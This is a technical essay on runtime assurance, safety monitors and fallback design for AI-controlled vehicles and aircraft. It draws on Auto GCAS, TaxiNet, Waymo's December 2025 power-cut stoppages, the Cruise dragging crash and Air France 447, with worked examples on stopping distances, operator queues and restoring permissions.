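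Reviewers of a permission rule need to sample the actions it withholds as well as the ones it allows. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report how often doctors agree with the system's denials as well as its approvals. According to TechTarget, the system escalated 28% of requests in the first five months, and doctors judged 31% of those escalations too cautious. So about 9% of all requests went to a doctor unnecessarily. Without the reviews, Utah could not tell those requests from the ones that needed a doctor.

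A doctor who reviews a withheld action can agree that stopping a drug would have been sensible, but if the patient keeps taking it, nobody learns whether stopping would have gone well. The hospital can learn more from patients whose doctors stop the drug themselves after the system has privately recommended stopping. Using these outcomes puts no one at extra risk, but they cover only the cases in which the doctor and the system agree, which are probably the easier ones.

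## Switching to a simpler, verified controller

An error limit for each action requires an estimate of how often the AI system is wrong, which can take hundreds of relevant test cases. For machines that move, engineers can often do without this estimate by using a design called runtime assurance. A controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine, and a simple monitor gives control to a verified backup before the machine gets into a situation the backup can't handle. Engineers then mainly have to prove that the monitor and the backup work, rather than the AI.

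### The parts of the system

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (*ASTM F3269*) trace the idea to Seto and colleagues, who proposed the "Simplex architecture" for control systems in 1998, and to Lui Sha, who applied it to aerospace in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, a fast, unverified program might sort a list, and a short check then tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow but verified program sorts the original list.

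The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides the work among five parts, which would look like this in a driverless car:

| Part | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the machine, unverified | Neural network that steers and accelerates |
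| Input manager | Checks the data that the other verified parts use | Comparison of radar and camera distances |
| Safety monitor | Decides which controller to use | Check that the car can still stop |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one controller | Software between the controllers and the brakes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the machine safe as a backup | Braking within the lane |

Under the standard, a company may use the system only where both a monitor and a backup work. This is similar to the proposal to let remote drivers take a car only where its fallback can stop it safely. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor and backup need the same level of assurance as the function they protect.

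*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again whenever they change the main controller. A company could retrain its driving model every month and keep the same safety proof. Drift in the model's inputs doesn't undermine the proof either, as long as the monitor's inputs stay good. A car with a bad driving model would still drive badly, because the backup would keep interrupting the model. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for poor design.

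### Switching while recovery is still possible

A program can sort a list twice, but a car can't take back a collision, so its monitor has to look ahead. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. They therefore define two sets of states:

A = states that break no safety rule at the moment

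S = states from which the backup can keep the machine in A from then on

S is the recoverable set. For a car whose backup simply brakes, a state is in S if the car can stop within the distance d to the nearest obstacle:

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. With t = 0.5 seconds and a = 6 metres per second squared, a car at 30 metres per second needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop.

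Suppose a car is 100 metres from an obstacle and travels 3 metres between the monitor's checks, which run every 0.1 seconds. Before letting the AI's next command through, the monitor calculates where the car will be at the next check and whether it could still stop from there. The car could stop from 97, 94 and 91 metres, but not from 88, so the backup takes over at 91 metres and the car stops with a metre to spare. If the monitor reacted only at 88 metres, after the car had left S, the car would hit the obstacle at about 18 km/h even with its brakes fully on.

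ASTM requires the trigger threshold to lie inside the limits the machine must never exceed. The gap between them has to cover the time needed to notice the problem, select and start the backup, and complete the recovery, so a metre is too little in practice. It is normal for the machine to cross the threshold, but the whole system has failed if it exceeds the outer limits.

Some machines can't stop, so their recovery has to end in another safe state. A fixed-wing aircraft might circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft might enter an orbit that stays clear of others. When S is too complicated to calculate in advance, the monitor can simulate the backup from the current state and check that it reaches such an end state safely. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model of the machine. But this method also allows unverified software to plan the recovery, because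 the machine can store the last plan that passed the check and follow it if no new plan passes.

Recovering from one danger can lead to another. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft might climb to avoid the ground and leave its approved area. A single system that accounts for both dangers can choose a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

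### How detection range limits speed

When a car's sensors can't see as far, its recoverable set shrinks. A cautious monitor assumes that a stationary obstacle may be waiting just beyond the detection range. Solving the stopping formula for the highest permitted speed gives

v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the limits are:

| Detection range | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
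|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 32 m/s (114 km/h) | 23 m/s (83 km/h) |
| 50 m | 22 m/s (78 km/h) | 16 m/s (57 km/h) |
| 25 m | 15 m/s (52 km/h) | 11 m/s (39 km/h) |

Cutting the range to a quarter roughly halves the speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The last column gives the limits on a slippery road. A monitor that assumes good grip will allow unsafe speeds there, as with the warehouse robot on the wet floor.

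If the range drops suddenly, the car may end up outside the recoverable set. Suppose it is travelling at 32 m/s when fog cuts its range from 100 metres to 50. If it then detects an obstacle 50 metres ahead, it can't stop in time, whichever controller is active. It has to slow down before it reaches the fog, perhaps in response to a weather report or a warning from another car. Gradual changes are easier to handle. At 22 m/s, gentle braking of 2 m/s² keeps up with a range that falls by about 8 metres every second.

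The table also applies only to stationary obstacles. If an identical car is approaching at the same speed and both brake when they see each other, each has only half the range in which to stop. The maximum speed for a range of 100 metres then falls from 32 m/s to 22 m/s.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch is abrupt, because the car either does what the AI wants or brakes hard. Near the edge of the recoverable set it may jump back and forth between the two, which wears out parts and jolts the passengers. A safety filter instead replaces the AI's command with the closest safe one:

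choose u to minimize (u − u_AI)², while keeping the machine in S

Many filters do this with a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −kh

where k is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when little is left, so it never falls below zero.

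For the car, ignoring reaction time, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, or d − v²/12. With k = 1 per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ 6h/v − 6

where u is the acceleration. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the AI asks to accelerate at 1 m/s², the result depends on the distance:

| Distance to obstacle | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after the filter |
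|---|---|---|
| 60 m | +2 m/s² | +1 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 50 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

The permitted set here is a range of accelerations that gets smaller as the car approaches the obstacle. If the AI itself commands braking of 3 m/s² at 50 metres, the filter does not change the command.

A filter usually has to solve a small optimization problem many times a second. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) derives a closed-form solution for filters that use a backup controller, so the computer can evaluate a formula instead. That could help on aircraft, where size, weight and power limits restrict onboard computers.

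### Allowing for sensing errors

These calculations use the exact distance and speed, but a real car has only estimates. A simple remedy is to subtract the largest plausible error from the measured distance. If the sensors report 50 metres of clear road and may be off by up to 10, the car should plan for 40 metres, and its top speed drops from 22 to 19 m/s. With a possible error of 20 metres, its top speed drops to 16 m/s.

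The necessary margin also depends on what the machine is doing. If the speedometer may read 1 m/s too low, the car needs about 4 extra metres to stop at a reading of 20 m/s, but only about 2 at a reading of 10 m/s.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build such margins into the filter. Let ε be the largest possible error in the estimated state. In simplified form, their condition is

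dh/dt + kh ≥ ε(c₁ + c₂|u|)

The filter calculates the left side from the estimated state. The constants c₁ and c₂ reflect how sharply the safety condition changes with the state. The term with |u| makes it harder for strong commands to meet the condition, because an error in the estimated state also causes an error in the predicted effect of a command. When ε is zero, the condition is the same as for an ordinary filter.

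Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to keep its balance. Its tilt reading had a constant error as large as the filter allowed for. The Segway left its safe range of tilt with an ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the new one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the position and tilt. In that test the error briefly reached 0.201, above the 0.2 the filter allowed for, so the proof did not strictly cover the run.

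If ε is too large, no command satisfies the condition. A car can then stop, but a Segway has to keep balancing. Engineers therefore often allow the filter to violate the condition at a high penalty. This ensures that it always produces a command, but the guarantee no longer holds.

The hardest part is finding a value of ε that stays correct. In the simplified model that Dean and colleagues use, part of the error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples near the current state. But mud on the lens increases the error without changing the number of examples, so the filter would keep using a margin that is too small. For degraded inputs, ε has to rise when a sensor check finds a problem, so the proof depends on how reliable that check is.

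### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from aircraft with human pilots. Since late 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the pilot is the unverified controller. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. Just before recovery would become impossible, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

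In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and says that crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Both organizations helped develop it, and the count of saves omits the crashes it failed to prevent. Still, an unconscious pilot in a dive has little chance without such a system, so the saves are strong evidence that it works. The Air Force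 was still expanding and upgrading the system this spring, according to its article *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the design, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. A 1995 study tested how late the system could act by having pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would accept a recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in 1.5 seconds. An earlier recovery would leave more room for errors in the terrain map, but that would not help if pilots responded by switching the system off.

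### Taxiing with a neural network

Boeing's TaxiNet is closer to the AI systems that runtime assurance is now meant to control. A neural network uses images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a system of this kind whose network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. A conventional controller uses the network's estimates to steer.

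Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). But *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that the network steered the aircraft off the runway from some starting positions in a flight simulator. The failures were worst near the runway's edges. Some arose because the camera is on one wing, so the view from the left of the centreline isn't a mirror image of the view from the right.

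Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes putting learned components inside a runtime assurance system. These components may still behave unexpectedly, but a monitor detects unsafe behaviour and switches to a safe alternative, which for taxiing could be braking to a stop.

In an invented example, an aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 2 m/s², needs 35 metres to stop. If it is pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline, it moves 1.8 metres sideways while stopping, and at 10 degrees it moves 6.1 metres. To stay within 10 metres of the centreline, it must start braking by the time it is 8.2 metres off at 3 degrees, or 3.9 metres off at 10 degrees. The monitor therefore needs both the position and the angle. If it gets them from the neural network, it won't detect the error when the network places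 the aircraft in the middle of the runway and it is actually at the edge.

### When the monitor shares the controller's sensors

The main weakness of runtime assurance is that degraded inputs can make the monitor fail along with the controller it guards. Suppose a driving AI overlooks an obstacle once every 10,000 kilometres, and a monitor catches 99% of the obstacles the AI overlooks. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once every million kilometres. But if half of the AI's errors come from glare that also keeps the monitor from detecting the obstacle, both miss one about every 20,000 kilometres. The monitor then only halves the number of missed obstacles, even though it still catches 99% of those the AI overlooks when there is no glare.

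An F-16 crash in South Korea in May 2023 shows how one fault can disable several protections. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the aircraft partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds, systems began to fail, including the inertial navigation, which shows the pilot where the horizon is, and Auto GCAS, which is meant to rescue a disoriented pilot. Air Force Times' *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (2024) reports that the pilot lost control in thick cloud and ejected safely, and that the crash destroyed a jet worth nearly $30 million.

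Giving Auto GCAS a separate power supply would not have been enough, because its requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a system it depends on has failed. With a wrong horizon, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Separate sensors help only if they work. In December 2023, another F-16 in South Korea lost its main flight instruments in dense cloud. The pilot turned to a standby instrument for the horizon, but it was showing errors too, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. This pilot also ejected safely. Because a backup is idle most of the time, someone has to test it regularly against the main system while the main system still works.

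When Auto GCAS shuts down, the pilot keeps flying. But an AI controller should lose permission to operate when its monitor no longer gets usable data, since nothing would then catch its errors. The backup should take over immediately, while the last good data are still recent, and it must be able to work with less information than the monitor needs. A car at 22 m/s needs about four seconds to stop, and it can probably follow its lane for that long using wheel sensors and its last clear view of the road. An aircraft in cloud can't stop, so its backup needs its own power supply and horizon sensor.

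## When stopping or handing over causes harm

Whenever permission rules withdraw an action, they depend on the system stopping or handing its work to a person, and both can cause harm. A stopped car may block a fire engine, and a person who takes over may not know what has gone wrong. Most systems can hand over their work, but some cannot safely stop. An aircraft in cloud, for example, has to keep flying.

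### What counts as a minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the vocabulary that defines the ODD, also defines the minimal risk condition. This is a "stable, stopped condition" that a vehicle should reach to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish a trip. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets the vehicle there, such as pulling onto a hard shoulder.

The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is misleading. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the definition requires a stable stop, which need not be the lowest-risk option. Brettin and colleagues distinguish the condition from a safe state, in which any remaining risk is reasonable. They add that J3016 classes stopping in the lane as "failure mitigation", not as reaching a minimal risk condition, and places it outside the document's scope.

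Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. Under J3016, a level 4 system reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 system relies on a person ready to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

### The San Francisco power cut

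On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later.

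In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals had failed by noon, but that its cars had no notable problems with them for hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections on already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

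Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. The backlog accounts for only part of the total, since some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic.

A few minutes' wait can matter a great deal when a car is in the way of emergency crews. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). City staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports.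 The surge in requests had also slowed the people the city needed to reach to get the cars moved.

### How a backlog forms

Requests for confirmation can quickly exceed what human operators can handle, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for confirmation once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. One operator can answer 120 requests an hour, so nine operators are enough. If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests per car per hour, the company needs 84 operators. With only 15, it can answer 1,800 of the 10,000 requests each hour, and the backlog grows by 8,200 an hour.

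The backlog soon stops growing at that rate, because a waiting car doesn't make new requests. More than 500 cars would be waiting within the first six minutes. The backlog levels off when about 180 cars are moving, since they make the 1,800 requests an hour that the operators can answer. The other 820 cars are stopped, and each waits about 27 minutes for an answer.

The company would therefore lose very little by parking 820 cars as soon as the surge began. The remaining 180 would cover about as much distance as all 1,000 would have, without blocking the streets. This supports Koopman, who told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. But parking takes time, because a car with a passenger has to end the trip somewhere sensible and may have to cross more dark signals on the way.

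Even in normal times, nine operators is a bare minimum. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to answer, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 34 seconds with nine operators and under two seconds with 12. But a few spare operators can cover only the chance variation that arises when cars need help for unrelated reasons, not a power cut, when all the cars need help at the same time.

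Waymo has disclosed too little for outsiders to repeat this calculation for its fleet. It told city supervisors in March 2026 that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but declined to give the ratio of operators to cars. The previous December, its fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). If all 70 assistants worked at once, there would be about one for every 36 cars, but they are unlikely to all be working on a Saturday evening.

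### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can fire only once a surge has begun, so at best it would have saved most of the 55 minutes before the suspension. An alert based on the number of dark signals could have come hours earlier, but it would also go off during small, harmless outages.

The company can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and make fewer requests. This loosens a permission rule in the middle of an emergency, which seems wrong until one counts the harm of waiting. Let p be the probability that a car makes a dangerous mistake if it crosses without asking, L the harm of that mistake, and W the harm of waiting for an answer. If the operator's answer is always right, crossing alone does less expected harm when

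p < W / L

Suppose an error while crossing does 10,000 units of harm (L) and a 30-second wait for an operator does 1. The car should then ask for help if its error rate is above 0.01%. If the wait grows to 27 minutes and does 50 units of harm, that limit rises to 0.5%. A car with an error rate of 0.1% should therefore ask when operators are free and cross alone when they are overloaded, so the rule needs the current waiting time as an input.

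Judging whether Waymo's cars meet such a limit requires evidence about p. If the cars made no dangerous mistakes in 7,000 crossings, the rule of three would put the upper bound on p at about 0.04%. But only the crossings that nobody had confirmed are relevant, and Waymo's figure doesn't separate them from the rest.

Critics want more than software changes. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules requiring remote operations to have backup capacity for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Smith suggests that poor management of the queue may have made the delays worse, and notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If ten cars are stuck in a line and the front car's request came in last, answering requests in order means the first nine answers go to cars that still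 can't move. Waymo has told the city that it now has a triage system.

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies have 30 seconds to answer first responders and two minutes to direct their cars out of an area that emergency officials have closed. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather.

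The rules also require companies to report every "immobilization". According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), this means a stop in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. Over 96% of the San Francisco stops would not count, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. The Public Utilities Commission's broader measure covers stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the figures in its regular reports.

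### When the connection fails

In San Francisco, the cars could at least reach the operators. Smith points out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help.

Something like this may have happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in traffic. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries.

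A July column on the Chinese news site ifeng attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy and made them stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. The column gives no source for its explanation, so it is weak evidence of the cause. If the column is right about the cause, the cars could still drive, and the fallback created the danger. A draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June, would require a car's onboard systems to handle a lost connection.

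### The Cruise crash

A car can also do harm by not waiting for a person. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise. Koopman reconstructs the crash from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. Its software wrongly identified a side impact and was programmed to respond to one by pulling out of the lane. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car moved off again and dragged her for 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

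*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that the car requested help from remote staff, but it didn't wait for their answer. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The dragging ended because a separate check detected that a wheel was slipping and stopped the car. Otherwise the dragging might have continued for up to 30 metres.

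Pulling over relied on the same perception software that had lost track of the pedestrian. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognize them. Pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane, but only if the car has correctly identified what is around it, which is especially doubtful after a collision.

Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least a remote operator's approval before it moved. The formula for crossing alone covers both this case and San Francisco's power cut, where waiting for approval was the problem. Collisions are rare, so an operator will usually be free and W is small. The probability p that the software has misunderstood the scene is much higher than usual after a collision, and moving with someone under the car does very great harm. Staying put for ten seconds does little. At a dark signal with a long queue of requests,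 p is low and W is high.

### Air France 447

Handing control to people who are already present can fail too. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, describes how the measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched from their normal mode to a more basic one, alternate law. This removed automatic protections that help keep the aircraft within its flight limits, according to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*.

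The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots had to fly by hand. Their control inputs destabilized the flight path, and they did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain returned after a minute and a half, but the crew never recognized the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings failed, and all 228 people on board died.

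The original fault, wrong readings on the three speed displays, lasted only 29 to 61 seconds. But the aircraft left its flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Neither copilot had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings.

Disconnecting the autopilot was a reasonable response to bad data, because an autopilot using a wrong airspeed can be dangerous. But the pilots received the same bad data with fewer protections, in a situation they had never practised. Ice had already blocked probes on other A330s in similar conditions, so the airline and manufacturer could have foreseen the handover and trained pilots for it. The BEA lists several crew errors among the causes, and a better response would probably have saved the aircraft. Designers who rely on such a response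 as a fallback still need evidence that ordinary crews can provide it.

### Takeover time and ignored alarms

A useful measure of takeover time would run from the first warning to the first correct action, and include people who never take that action. The term often means only the time a person needs to get their hands on the controls, which is too narrow. On Air France 447, the copilots were soon making control inputs but still had not understood the situation four minutes later. The Cruise staff connected quickly, but the car had already acted.

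Suppose half of drivers can take over correctly within 4 seconds, but one in 20 needs more than 12. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 120 metres in 4 seconds and 360 metres in 12. A warning 200 metres before the end of the operating envelope would be enough for the typical driver but not for the slowest 5%, and Tesla's late alerts left some drivers much less time than such a warning would give. The car can shorten the distance it travels by slowing down while it waits for the driver. If it braked gently, at 1 metre per second squared, it would travel 288 metres in 12 seconds instead of 360, and its speed would fall to 18 metres per second.

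More warnings do not always help. On Air France 447, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew did not recover from the stall. AVweb attributes this to a breakdown in the crew's cooperation and "loss of cognitive control", so the case is evidence that people under stress can miss an alarm. It does not show that these pilots had learned to ignore one.

Other cases also suggest that people learn to distrust warnings and interventions. Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert after nurses complained about the number of alarms, and an F-16 pilot expected colleagues to disable Auto GCAS after one needless pull-up.

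False alarms can weaken a fallback that depends on people responding to warnings. Suppose people respond to an alarm about as often as it has turned out to be right. One alarm detects 99% of faults, but only one in ten of its warnings is real, so people act on about 10% of all faults. Another detects 80% of faults, but half its warnings are real, so people act on 40%. A designer who counts only the faults detected would choose the first alarm, although it prevents far less harm in this model. Real people don't follow the model exactly, and some alarms are too important to ignore even when most are false.

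### Designing a better fallback

A graded fallback has several steps, so the system doesn't have to go straight from normal operation to a dead stop. For a robotaxi in a power cut, the steps might be:

| Situation | Fallback |
|---|---|
| A dark signal, with operators free | Ask for confirmation and wait before the intersection |
| No answer after 30 seconds | Cross as at a four-way stop if the way is clear, or take another route |
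| Requests surging across the district | Accept no new trips and park away from main roads |
| Connection lost | Pull over with onboard systems |
| Steering or main sensors failing | Stop in the lane with hazard lights on |

Stopping in the lane comes last because it is the most likely to block others or cause a rear-end crash. The second step is acceptable only if the cars have shown a low enough error rate without confirmation. After a collision, the order has to change, and the car should stay where it is until someone has checked around and under it. Some of these steps need a verified backup controller that still works when the main one has failed.

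Brettin and colleagues describe two related designs for remotely driven cars, both of which require the system to prepare a fallback before the connection fails. In one, the system anticipates a lost connection and enters a safe mode before control is gone, then stops, pulls over or drives on depending on how long the connection is down. In the other, the car keeps a corridor ahead free of obstacles so that it can brake there if the connection drops.

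A company can reduce the cost of staffing for the worst case by sharing operators between cities. In the earlier example, ten cities with 1,000 cars each would need 840 operators in total if each city prepared separately for a power cut. If only one city loses power at a time, a shared pool of 159 operators can handle the 19,000 requests an hour from all ten. Sharing doesn't help when a software fault or a cloud failure affects every city at once. The company then needs a smaller fleet or a way for cars to operate without operators' answers.

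An early warning can make many of these requests unnecessary. In November 2026, heavy rain stalled several Waymo cars in San Francisco, and the company halted its service for a day. The following week, it stopped service at 4 am on Monday, before the next storms arrived, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Passengers lost their rides in Thanksgiving week, including on any streets that stayed passable. That is a real drawback, but cars already in a depot can't block an ambulance. Forecasts can't replace the other measures, because power cuts and earthquakes come without notice.

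Finally, a company needs to test the fallback under the conditions that will trigger it. A good test would send out hundreds of cars at once, in a simulation if necessary, with too few operators, busy phone lines and some depots without power, as happened at Waymo's own facilities in December 2025. Sending one car through a dark traffic signal 1,000 times would never reveal a backlog, because an operator would always be free. The test should also last for hours, because a car that can wait safely for ten minutes may need rescuing after three hours. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in the city's holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours.

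## Restoring permissions, and who decides

After a storm, a robotaxi company has to decide when its parked cars may drive again. It should usually be slower to restore a permission than to withdraw one, because one failure is much stronger evidence than one success. Suppose a system is either good, with an error rate of 0.1%, or bad, with an error rate of 5%. An error is 50 times as likely from the bad system, so it multiplies the odds that the system is bad by 50. A correct action multiplies those odds by only 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951. The number of correct actions needed to cancel out one error is therefore

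ln(50) / −ln(0.951) ≈ 78

Restoring a permission too early is usually more harmful than restoring it too late, because acting early can injure someone, while restoring it late often only causes delay. Waiting is harder to justify when the fallback used in the meantime does serious harm.

### Separate thresholds

The robotaxi in the sample specification must stop when its rain sensor reads more than 4 mm per hour. Suppose steady rain falls at about that rate, and the sensor's readings, taken once a minute, vary randomly around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Half of the readings will be above the limit, so the permission will switch on or off about 30 times an hour. Each switch could mean pulling over with a passenger on board or setting off again into traffic.

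Engineers prevent this with two thresholds, a technique called hysteresis that is also common in thermostats. For example, the car might lose its permission when a reading exceeds 4 and regain it only after ten minutes of readings below 3:

| Time | Rain reading | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 3.8 | Drive | Drive |
| 14:01 | 4.2 | Stop | Stop |
| 14:02 | 3.9 | Drive | Stop |
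| 14:03 | 4.1 | Stop | Stop |
| 14:20 | 2.7 (first below 3) | Drive | Stop |
| 14:30 | 2.6 | Drive | Drive |

In steady rain of 4 mm, only about one reading in 2,300 would fall below 3, and ten in a row almost never would.

The disadvantage is that if the rain eases to 3.5 mm and stays there, the cars remain parked all afternoon in conditions they are approved for. A more precise sensor reduces this loss of service. With a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, a lower threshold of 3.7 mm would prevent most of the switching. The waiting time should depend on the weather pattern. If showers arrive 15 minutes apart, a ten-minute wait sends the cars out shortly before the next shower, while a 30-minute wait keeps them parked.

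### Restrictions that a person has to lift

Automatic restoration works when the trigger measures the danger itself, as with rain, because the danger ends when the trigger clears. It doesn't work when the trigger is only a symptom, which can clear while the danger remains. For example, a collision sensor stops signaling after the impact, but there may still be someone under the car. A restriction can also remove the signal that caused it. A system that no longer acts makes no errors, so its recent error rate falls to zero even if nothing has been fixed.

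In such cases the restriction should latch, which means that it stays in force until a person lifts it. The corrected 737 MAX software latches MCAS off in this way. A robotaxi company might use a mixture:

| Trigger | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|
| Rain above the limit | Ten minutes of readings below the lower threshold |
| Blurred camera | Cleaning, then a sharp image of a known target |
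| Drift alarm | A person finds the cause and checks recent cases |
| Rise in the error rate | New test cases collected after the repair |
| Collision | Someone inspects the car and the area around it |

A latched restriction stays in place until someone lifts it, so a person must be available to do that, and that person can get careless after many false alarms. Requiring a written cause before anyone can lift a restriction makes carelessness less likely, and the records will show which triggers fire too often. The restriction should also allow a safe fallback. For example, a self-driving car with a drift alarm may have to be barred from starting new trips, but it still needs permission to leave a live traffic lane.

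### How many cases are enough

By the 3/n rule, showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 relevant cases without an error. If the system makes one error, the required number n is the smallest that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, with p = 0.01

The left side is the probability that a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would make at most one error in n cases. This gives n = 473, or 628 if two errors are allowed.

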